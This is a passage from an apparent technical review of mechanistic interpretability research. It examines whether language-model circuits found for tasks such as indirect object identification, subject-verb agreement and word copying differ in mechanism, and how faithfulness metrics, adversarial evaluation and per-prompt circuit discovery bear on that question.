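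Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports made their soft circuits more stable and their answers more accurate. The subtasks in this test were random fifths of the data, so the test measures how much circuits vary between random samples, not whether a model uses one method across different kinds of question. All the evidence is correlational. A model might be less accurate because its circuits differ, or both might result from how often each kind of problem appeared in training.

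### Circuits for tasks or for templates

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible. A task can be worded in endless ways, and if each template can have its own circuit, no sample of templates can cover every circuit. They are also sceptical of attempts to control a model by intervening on a task's circuit, because the effect on unseen templates is unpredictable.

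The two prompts about senators and teachers give an example, scored by the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit 0.07, but the circuit from the senators prompt scored −0.22, so it favoured the wrong verb forms. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, scoring 0.26 against the full model's 0.35. The example shows that a circuit for one template can favour the wrong verb forms on another, but one pair of prompts can't show how common this is.

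Wu and colleagues think the models are partly at fault. They argue that people can solve all versions of IOI with one procedure, so a model that needs several is wasteful, and they propose training models to use a single circuit. Sun similarly argues from learning theory that a model with duplicate mechanisms takes longer to describe and has weaker guarantees of generalising. Both arguments rely on the assumption that circuits with different edges implement different algorithms, which the overlap figures can't establish.

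Franco and colleagues conclude that because per-prompt circuits form clusters, a researcher can study one representative from each cluster instead of a single average for the whole task. This separates mechanisms that averaging would blend, such as the two ways signals reach head 9.9. Wu and colleagues object that this approach gives up generality, which was the reason for studying tasks. They would rather redefine a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but acknowledge that no one yet has a principled way to decide which templates belong together.

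The disagreement is largely about how the number of clusters grows as templates are added. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings in two orders produced only two main clusters on IOI, and the SVA templates also fell into two groups. If new templates keep fitting into existing clusters, a handful of circuits could cover most of a task. In Pythia-160M, the clusters follow the wording, so every new phrase might add another cluster. One could test this by adding templates until new clusters stop appearing, or until it is clear that they will keep appearing.

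## Whether different-looking circuits compute the same thing

A low Jaccard index between two circuits is weak evidence that they work differently. Models often have more than one route to an answer, and a method that prunes edges may keep any of them.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a graph has three edges, s, p and q, which run from three different heads to the output. The model gives the right answer as long as s and at least one of p and q are intact. As in the zebra example, a small change in the data can decide whether ACDC keeps p or q. If deleting p changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC returns the circuit {s, q}, and if the change is slightly more than the threshold, it returns {s, p}. Both circuits reproduce all the model's answers, but their Jaccard index is only 1/3.

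Redundancy also affects the result when researchers combine circuits. If five circuits all kept edge s, but three also kept p and the other two kept q, only s would be in all five, and s can't produce the answer alone. Keeping every edge that appears in at least three circuits would give s and p, which together can produce it.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reran ACDC on IOI with the same threshold but varied the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

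They also searched for alternative circuits. An optimiser chose edges that performed IOI with every other edge set to zero, and was penalised for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal use, but their results suggest that the circuits are less independent. Deleting the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the 96 shared edges are important to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is disabled. An optimiser can also assemble a circuit that the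 model doesn't normally use, as Drori showed with a nonsense task.

Across 20 runs of the search, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. A circuit of only those 11 edges still gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts, so circuits that overlap very little can still share a few edges that are enough to do the task on most prompts.

Three of the edges form a single path from the input, through the first MLP block and one head, to the output. This path alone is right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model breaks the path but leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model has other routes. Removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, so the edges must also contribute to those other routes.

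### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so the count probably includes many that differ only by a superfluous connection.

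They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron so that the gates matched the activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, so even a researcher who has settled on one circuit may not know which algorithm it implements.

Across many networks each trained on one logic gate, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training on up to four gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone.

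Méloux and colleagues call this a lack of identifiability, a statistical term meaning that the data and assumptions don't single out one answer. They point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It does matter to someone who wants to explain how the model computes its answer. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

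### Copying common and rare words

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can test whether the circuits they find are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and varies only how common the words are. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model should predict the target next, just as D should follow "A B C D … A B C".

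The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new words and prompts each time, and obtained 75 circuits. Within each model, they used the same pruning threshold for every condition.

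Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. The researchers found no reliable sign that the circuits compute different things. They call this phantom specialization, because the structural differences alone could suggest that the model has specialised circuits for rare and common words.

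### Moving edges between bands

To test for specialisation, the researchers sorted edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits contained them. They use two definitions of the shared core:

- The universal core contains the edges found in all five conditions.
- The majority core contains the edges found in at least three of the five.

Edges found in only one condition are band-specific.

The transfer test starts with the universal core, adds the band-specific edges from one band, and measures how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others. If the added edges perform a computation that only their own band needs, they should be of little use elsewhere. The results, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

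| Pythia model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The same number of random edges added only 0.01 to 0.03.

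However, the test may not have isolated the band-specific edges. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the difference in accuracy between the universal core and the full circuit. This suggests that the researchers added every circuit edge outside the universal core, including many that also appear in other bands' circuits. If so, the test shows that whole circuits work almost as well on other bands, but gives little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

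A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remains on the circuit's own band. The researchers attribute it to counterfactual ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation does so much damage that the added edges gain at most 0.004 on any band, too little for an advantage of that size to appear. With mean ablation, the advantage in these models is larger, about 0.05 to 0.07, but not statistically significant. Frequency may still have a small real effect.

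Circuits for rare words also worked better on common words than the reverse, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The difference was 5 to 14 percentage points in the other models. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That would mean the model uses more of the same circuit for rare words, but a circuit found from common words still doesn't fully explain how it copies rare ones.

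### The shared core

The universal core performs poorly by itself, with 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 70M model and 14% in the 1.4B model. In models above 70M, the majority core closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Redundant routes such as p and q would produce this pattern. The 70M model is only 30% to 67% accurate on the task, so the estimate for that model is unstable.

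The majority core seems to vary from band to band, though. In the 1.4B model, its versions for different bands have a mean Jaccard index of 0.656, apparently because each contains only the widely shared edges that are also in that band's own circuit. A stronger test would run a single set of edges on all the bands.

The heads in the universal core fit what researchers already know about copying. Many are previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, or induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern on these prompts are in the universal core.

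### Repeated extraction

Running ACDC again on the same band shows how much of the variation is noise. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Even so, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models.

Across the models, 87% to 93% of band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three runs, while 57% to 82% of universal edges appeared in all three. Some of this contrast follows from the definitions, because an edge that ACDC selects only occasionally is unlikely to appear in several conditions. But most band-specific edges don't recur across runs, so they can't be a stable feature of how the model handles their band.

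### Swapping internal states

The researchers also compared the bands without using circuits. They ran a model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the last token, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates of swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

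These high percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and a late one in the other two. By then, the residual stream at the last token already contains the answer, so the swap shows that the model represents its answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

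The full models reached their final answer later for low-frequency words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for high-frequency ones (61% to 72%). The extracted circuits showed nearly the same delay.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The transfer tests use edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry values from the clean prompt and all other edges carry values from the corrupted one. Many studies use the more lenient source-level evaluation, in which a component with at least one selected edge sends clean values along all of its edges. In the graph for the 1.4B model, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges. If ACDC selects one of them, the other 391 also carry clean values under source-level evaluation.

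Source-level evaluation raised the universal core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who used only this method would conclude that the core was nearly sufficient, even though it is incomplete. Full circuits in the 1.4B model could gain at most 12 points, because their edge-level accuracy is already about 88%.

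Source-level evaluation is especially misleading when comparing circuits because it treats two circuits with the same heads but different edges as identical. It therefore can't show whether the difference in edges matters.

### A control with two known rules

Most of these tests found little difference between bands. To check that the tests could detect a difference if one existed, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the prompt's last word in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying, while disabling MLP blocks impaired only the lookup.

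In those six models, the tests clearly separated the rules. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and adding one rule's edges to the shared core did not help with the other rule. The methods can therefore detect a difference this large between mechanisms, but two mechanisms that use mostly the same heads would be harder to tell apart.

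The researchers then repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, again varying how common the nouns were. Each band's edges produced 94% to 99% as much gain on other bands as on their own, and the majority core was about as accurate as the full circuits in all five models. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models they transferred worse than circuits for common words. They had transferred better in copying, so that pattern is not general. The researchers did not swap internal states on this task.

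The copying experiment could also have missed some kinds of specialisation. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Because the circuits don't distinguish token positions, they would transfer between two bands even if the bands used the same edge at different tokens. The experiment also didn't test whether the same head carries different features for different bands.

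### Words and sentence frames

These findings are compatible with Franco and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 small handles the two name orders in IOI with different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words inside a fixed frame, so the model always had to find the same thing in the same place, whereas changing the order of the names changes where the answer is.

Testing whether circuits transfer between templates would help determine whether the different IOI circuits are interchangeable. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a similar test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges for each variant, and ran each circuit on the other variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit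 by more than sampling noise in the test prompts could explain.

Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither.

When circuits were tested on the opposite name order, transfer always succeeded in at least one direction. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit had a faithfulness of 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit reached only 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.85 for the BABA circuit. This gap fits the shortcut that Franco and colleagues found in BABA prompts, which an ABBA circuit would lack. But the BABA circuit must also contain a route that works on ABBA prompts.

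Four of the seven failures in both directions were in IOI. Three of these came from replacing the names with single letters, one in each of the three models. This replacement changes the words but not their order, so the distinction between words and frames is too simple. A model may process rare and common words the same way but process names differently from single letters.

The other three failures were in a task that requires the model to recall which object is in which box, and all three involved changing the position of the object in question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the third object had a faithfulness of 0.39 on prompts about the eighth object, compared with 0.93 for the eighth object's circuit.

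Rai and colleagues estimated noise by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. They therefore don't show how much worse a second circuit from the same variant would have done. A more decisive test would combine their variants with repeated extraction:

1. Find at least three circuits for each template, using fresh names each time.
2. Run every circuit on every template, with clean values only on its selected edges.
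3. Compare the loss of faithfulness between templates with the loss between repeated extractions from one template.
4. Build a majority core across the templates and run this single set of edges on each of them.

If the losses were similar and the core worked on every template, low overlap would be no reason to think that the templates need different circuits. If each template's circuit failed on the other template by much more than repeated extractions did, the templates would depend on different edges. Transfer in only one direction would suggest that one template needs only part of the circuit that the other needs.

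A single circuit found from a mixture of templates could be faithful to each template even if the templates don't share a computation, because it could combine a separate circuit for each. Rai and colleagues found one circuit from a mixture of two tasks, addition and the box task, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. About 70% of the mixed circuit's edges were in one task's circuit but not the other's, so it was largely two circuits joined together.

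Even if each template's circuit worked on the other template, part of the claim by Franco and colleagues would remain untested, because a single edge can carry both of the signals that head 9.9 receives in the two name orders. To test that part, a researcher would have to restrict each edge to the directions that carried its signals on one template, then check whether the circuit still works on the other.

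## How well a shared circuit explains a single prompt

A circuit found from a whole dataset can explain a single answer poorly, because it may include edges that the model needs only for other prompts and leave out edges that matter only for this one. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found from a mixture of addition and box prompts is an extreme case. Of its edges, 43% were in the circuit found from addition alone, and 55% were only in the circuit for the box task. Someone who used it to explain how the model answered "10 + 50 =" would mostly be looking at edges for tracking objects in boxes.

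The alternative is to find a circuit from just the prompt being explained. Wu and Barez call this a query circuit. It should exclude edges that serve only other prompts, but it is harder to find.

### The cost of using one prompt

Wu and Barez used EAP-IG to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges for the IOI task, using either scores averaged over the dataset or scores from a single prompt. The dataset-level circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. The single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% on average, even though each was tested only on the prompt used to find it.

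The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 65% describes the whole dataset, so overshooting on some prompts can offset falling short on others, while the second figure averages separate scores. Running the dataset-level circuit on each prompt separately would give a fairer comparison.

Wu and Barez give two reasons for the gap. The first is gradient noise. An attribution score depends on the slope of the metric, which can be erratic, so an edge that carries irrelevant information sometimes gets a high score. Averaging over many prompts shrinks such scores. An edge that scores 0.6 on one prompt and zero on 99 others averages 0.006 and ranks low. But in the circuit for that one prompt, it takes the place of a useful edge.

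The second reason is that attribution scores rate edges one at a time, but a circuit has to work with everything outside it corrupted at once. Two redundant edges can both get low scores, and a circuit that leaves out both will fail. Averaging scores across prompts doesn't correct this, because the same error can occur on every prompt. More interpolation steps in EAP-IG don't help either, since they only refine the estimates for single edges.

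Harder prompts make the problem much worse. Wu and Barez also studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. On the astronomy questions, single-prompt circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total, to do better than randomly chosen edges.

### Normalised deviation faithfulness

The usual faithfulness score is erratic when the full model scores almost the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. Wu and Barez give an example from the MMLU marketing questions, where the metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10. Its faithfulness is

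$$\frac{0.10 - (-0.16)}{-0.04 - (-0.16)} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.2$$

Taken literally, the circuit recovers more than twice the model's performance. In fact, it leans towards the right option while the full model leans slightly away from it. Wu and Barez therefore propose normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), which measures the circuit's distance from the full model in either direction:

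$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{b - m}{b - b'}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

As before, $m$ is the circuit's score, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. The circuit in the example is off by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so its NDF is 0. Ordinary faithfulness scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both become an NDF of 0.8.

Because NDF always lies between 0 and 1, one odd prompt can't dominate an average. But NDF still divides the error by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which is small for this prompt. If the gap had been 0.8 instead of 0.12, the same error of 0.14 would have given an NDF of about 0.83. An NDF of 0 can therefore result from a small error on a prompt where the model's own behaviour is weak, or from a very large error on any prompt.

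### Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found from a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the model's answer to the original prompt better than the original prompt's own circuit did. They suggest that attribution scores separate important edges from unimportant ones only roughly, so small differences in the scores decide whether a small circuit works. Their method, best-of-N sampling, takes advantage of this:

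1. Write several paraphrases of the prompt (usually nine).
2. Compute EAP-IG scores for the original and for each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the desired size from each set of scores.
4. Run all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

The last step requires new runs of the model for every circuit size. Two faster variants reuse the winning circuits from a few sizes. Interpolated best-of-N (iBoN) starts with the winning circuit just below the desired size and adds the highest-scoring new edges from the next larger one. Given winning circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges, it makes a 7,500-edge circuit by adding 2,500 edges from the larger to the smaller. The other variant, BoN-CSM (constraint-adaptive score matrix), ranks every edge by the size of the smallest winning circuit that contains it, breaks ties by attribution score, and takes edges from the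 top until the circuit reaches the desired size.

On nine MMLU subjects, best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, had an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG, using only the original prompt, needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level. Full best-of-N sampling took about 14 times as long as EAP-IG. The faster variants did better than EAP-IG but worse than full sampling.

The corrupted prompts kept the four options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the NDF of 0.6 measures only how well the circuits explain the question's effect on the model's preferences among those options. Random circuits also get an NDF of 0.1 to 0.2 on these questions, so a baseline of zero is slightly too low.

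Averaging the scores over the original prompt and its paraphrases worked no better than using the original alone. Wu and Barez suggest that the average gives too little weight to edges that only the original needs. The result also casts some doubt on gradient noise as the main problem, because averaging ten prompts should reduce independent noise by a factor of about three. It may matter more that the scores ignore how edges combine, which best-of-N sampling can partly get around because it tests whole circuits.

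### Whether the chosen circuit is specific to the prompt

Best-of-N sampling chooses a circuit by its score on the same prompt that the circuit is supposed to explain, so the chosen circuit may have matched one number by luck. But luck alone is not enough, since on the astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez also tried keeping the best result after adding random noise to the original prompt's scores, or after randomly replacing 10% or 30% of its circuit's edges. Both methods had some success at finding small, faithful circuits, though less than paraphrasing, so part of the gain probably comes from having ten attempts.

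For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other prompts drawn at random from the dataset, so the selected circuit may come from a sentence about different people. For one prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: the dataset-level circuit, the prompt's own circuit and those from five other prompts. All seven shared 66 edges. Across prompts, the Jaccard index between single-prompt and dataset-level circuits averaged about 0.3, whereas random circuits of this size would have an index below 0.01. Wu and Barez take this overlap as preliminary evidence that the circuits are variants of one mechanism. If they are right, best-of-N sampling on IOI mostly finds a good version of the shared circuit.

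They also tested necessity by disabling each query circuit in the full model, which gave very low NDF scores. However, the scores were just as low when they disabled the less faithful circuits found by the other methods, so this test doesn't show that best-of-N sampling found the right edges.

An experiment on gender bias gives better evidence that high-scoring circuits contain something useful. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun, and found ten circuits for each. They then used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and worst circuits, and set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits also had a larger effect per feature, so the difference was not only due to their having more gender features. Measured in probability, the bias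 fell by only 0.063 even for the best circuits, from an average of 0.542.

These results don't establish that a circuit is specific to its prompt. If each winning circuit did equally well on other questions from the same subject, it would be a general circuit for such questions. Running it on a new paraphrase of its own question would show how much of its score came from the selection.

Rai and colleagues propose a compromise between finding one circuit for the whole dataset and finding one for every prompt. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, computes attribution scores for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per cluster. Averaging within a cluster still reduces noise, with less risk of mixing mechanisms than averaging over the whole dataset. But the clusters depend on the same noisy single-prompt scores, and Rai and colleagues treat them as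 hypotheses to test. In their experiments, circuits from different clusters were faithful to different prompts.

### The worst prompts for published circuits

Dataset-level circuits can also score well on average but fail badly on some prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which recovers 87% of the logit difference overall. On single prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. When scores vary this much, a good average may partly reflect errors that cancel out.

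uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the worst cases directly. They tested published circuits for IOI and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, and for a docstring task in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks. In the docstring task, the model has to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. They used resample ablation and compared the full model's output distribution $p$ with the circuit's distribution $q$ by their KL divergence:

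$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $t$, and it is zero if the distributions are identical. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. They then repeated the test with a million matched pairs, in which the corrupted prompt differed from the clean one only as in the original studies. In IOI, for example, a matched pair has the same place and object but different names.

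| Circuit | Mean, all combinations | Maximum, all combinations | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The first test is harsh because, when the corrupted prompt has a different object, the ablation also changes information that the IOI circuit was never meant to carry. In most of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them". The matched pairs are a fairer test, but the IOI circuit still failed on some of them. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The full model favoured "Stephen", while the circuit favoured "Jacob" by more than six logits over any other token. If the full model had given "Stephen" a probability of 1, the measured divergence of 7.07 would mean that the circuit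 gave it a probability of about 1 in 1,200.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly with romantic objects. Of the ten worst matched prompts they list, seven involve a kiss or a necklace, although the data contain eight kinds of object. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A basketball appears in two of the other three, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

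In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs from the first test used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. The circuit usually predicted `file` even though the clean prompt had no such parameter, so edges outside the circuit must carry information about parameter names. The greater-than circuit had no comparable failure. Its top answer matched the full model's in all ten of its worst pairs from the first test, which had late years such as 1694 that leave few valid answers.

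A sample can bound a percentile but not the true maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent pairs, the 96th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. Detecting rarer failures requires larger samples, and no sample can rule them out entirely.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a bound instead of sampling. They join the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input. Verification software then checks that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a small region around each example. So far, they have tested this only on image models, whose inputs vary continuously. Replacing "drink" with "kiss" in a prompt is a discrete change, so a guarantee for a small region around one prompt wouldn't necessarily cover the other prompt.

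### Dividing by a small behaviour

Wu and colleagues, who developed CEAP, argue that extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts are mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, which is the distance between the ordinary faithfulness score and 1. NDF is 1 minus this distance, with the distance capped at 1. They call the score's denominator, $b - b'$, the full model's behaviour $Q$.

If averaging over prompts caused the extreme scores, finding a separate circuit for each prompt should remove them. Wu and colleagues tried this on one SVA template in GPT-2 small. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. That prompt's score also varied erratically with circuit size. It was 0.267 with 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit. Because a small circuit can match a single number by accident, they also report "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the worst score among circuits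 of a given size or larger.

By this measure, the prompts with the smallest $|Q|$ tended to have the worst scores. But the absolute gap between the circuit and the full model tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the extreme scores came mainly from dividing by a small number.

This leaves the question of why the relative error grows as $|Q|$ shrinks. If every edge's contribution shrank in proportion, a circuit would recover the same share of the behaviour on every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest edges change much more than the weak ones, which they call selective contribution scaling. Suppose a circuit keeps the two strongest of 12 edges, and the contributions simply add up:

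| | Two strongest edges | Ten weaker edges | Total | Share recovered | Amount missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong behaviour | 4 and 3 | 0.1 each | 8 | 88% | 1 |
| Weak behaviour | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.08 each | 1.5 | 47% | 0.8 |

The circuit misses less in absolute terms on the second prompt but looks much less faithful.

This mechanism can't produce an unfaithfulness of 20 by itself. If all contributions are positive and add up, unfaithfulness is at most 1, which happens when the circuit recovers nothing. Larger values require either interactions between edges or positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. For example, if one edge contributes 1 and another −0.95, $Q$ is 0.05, and a circuit with only the first edge has an unfaithfulness of 19. Wu and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, so their analysis doesn't distinguish cancellation from a large number of weak edges.

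The evidence consists of correlations, which mostly held across templates for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In the greater-than task, a partial exception, the absolute gap first rose with $|Q|$ and then fell, so the test of this trend excluded prompts in the top 30% of each template's range.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, which gives little weight to prompts with a small $|Q|$. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit when the division is done for each prompt and the results are then averaged. Suppose the full model's behaviour is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.5. Adding first gives a perfect faithfulness of 4.1 / 4.1 = 1 because the two errors cancel. Averaging the two ratios gives 2.95, mostly because the ratio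 on the weaker prompt is 5. Dividing the average absolute error by the average behaviour gives an error of about 20%, which summarises this circuit better.

### Failures that small denominators don't explain

Small denominators probably explain the outliers of tens of thousands of per cent, since it is hard to get such a score without dividing by a number close to zero. They are a less convincing explanation for the wide spread among ordinary IOI prompts. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task is 3.56, so the denominator is presumably not close to zero for most of those prompts.

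This argument doesn't apply to the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because KL divergence involves no division by the model's behaviour. The full model also had a clear preference on the prompt about Stephen and Jacob, favouring "Stephen" by more than three logits over any other token. The argument doesn't account for the dependence on templates either, because a difference in raw probabilities showed that the circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong verb forms on the teachers prompt.

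Even where the argument does apply, a small absolute error can matter when explaining a single answer. On the marketing question, the circuit was off by only 0.14, but that was enough to make it favor the right option, which the model slightly disfavored, so the circuit can't explain why the model leaned the wrong way.

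## Separating task-specific parts from machinery every task uses

A part that appears in the circuit for every IOI prompt may have nothing to do with indirect objects. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a likely example. It processes every token before the later layers read it, so disabling it would damage almost anything the model does. A block like this can remain in the strictest intersection of per-prompt circuits and pass a necessity test, whatever the task. Researchers have to look at the circuits for other tasks to find out whether a recurring part is specific to one task.

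### Early evidence of reuse

Researchers who first compared circuits across tasks welcomed shared parts, because critics had complained that a circuit explains one task and teaches nothing general about the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) responded to this criticism in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by comparing IOI with the Colored Objects task. A prompt for this task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects.

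The two circuits contained 32 attention heads between them and shared 25 (78%). Both detect a repeated word and use that repetition to direct the mover heads. The repeated word is the name to avoid in IOI but the object to look up in Colored Objects, so in Colored Objects three heads that gather information about the question replace the S-inhibition heads.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads, along with a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention in effect supplied the answer, so the rise alone proves little. The mover heads provide better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and their average contribution to the answer roughly tripled. The link from inhibition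 heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names.

The 78% overlap covers only attention heads, since the study did not patch MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues point out that circuits don't always overlap this much, since the published greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the IOI circuit. But three tasks, two of them related, are too few to show how widely a model uses the shared heads.

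In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested whether circuits combine like building blocks. They trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and writing a string twice. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of activations that reproduced the model's output when the others were fixed at their averages.

The circuit for writing a string twice was 6% accurate at "echo", the task of copying a string and repeating its last symbol. The circuit for reversing a string was 0% accurate at echo. Their union was 78% accurate at echo but only 10% accurate at reversing, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. The union is also larger, with about 28% of the model's activations, compared with 20% and 16% for the two circuits. Adding random activations to the first circuit until it is as large as the union would show how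 much of the gain at echo comes from size.

Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols had a Jaccard index of 0.42, one of the highest in the study, but the reversing circuit was only 1% accurate at swapping.

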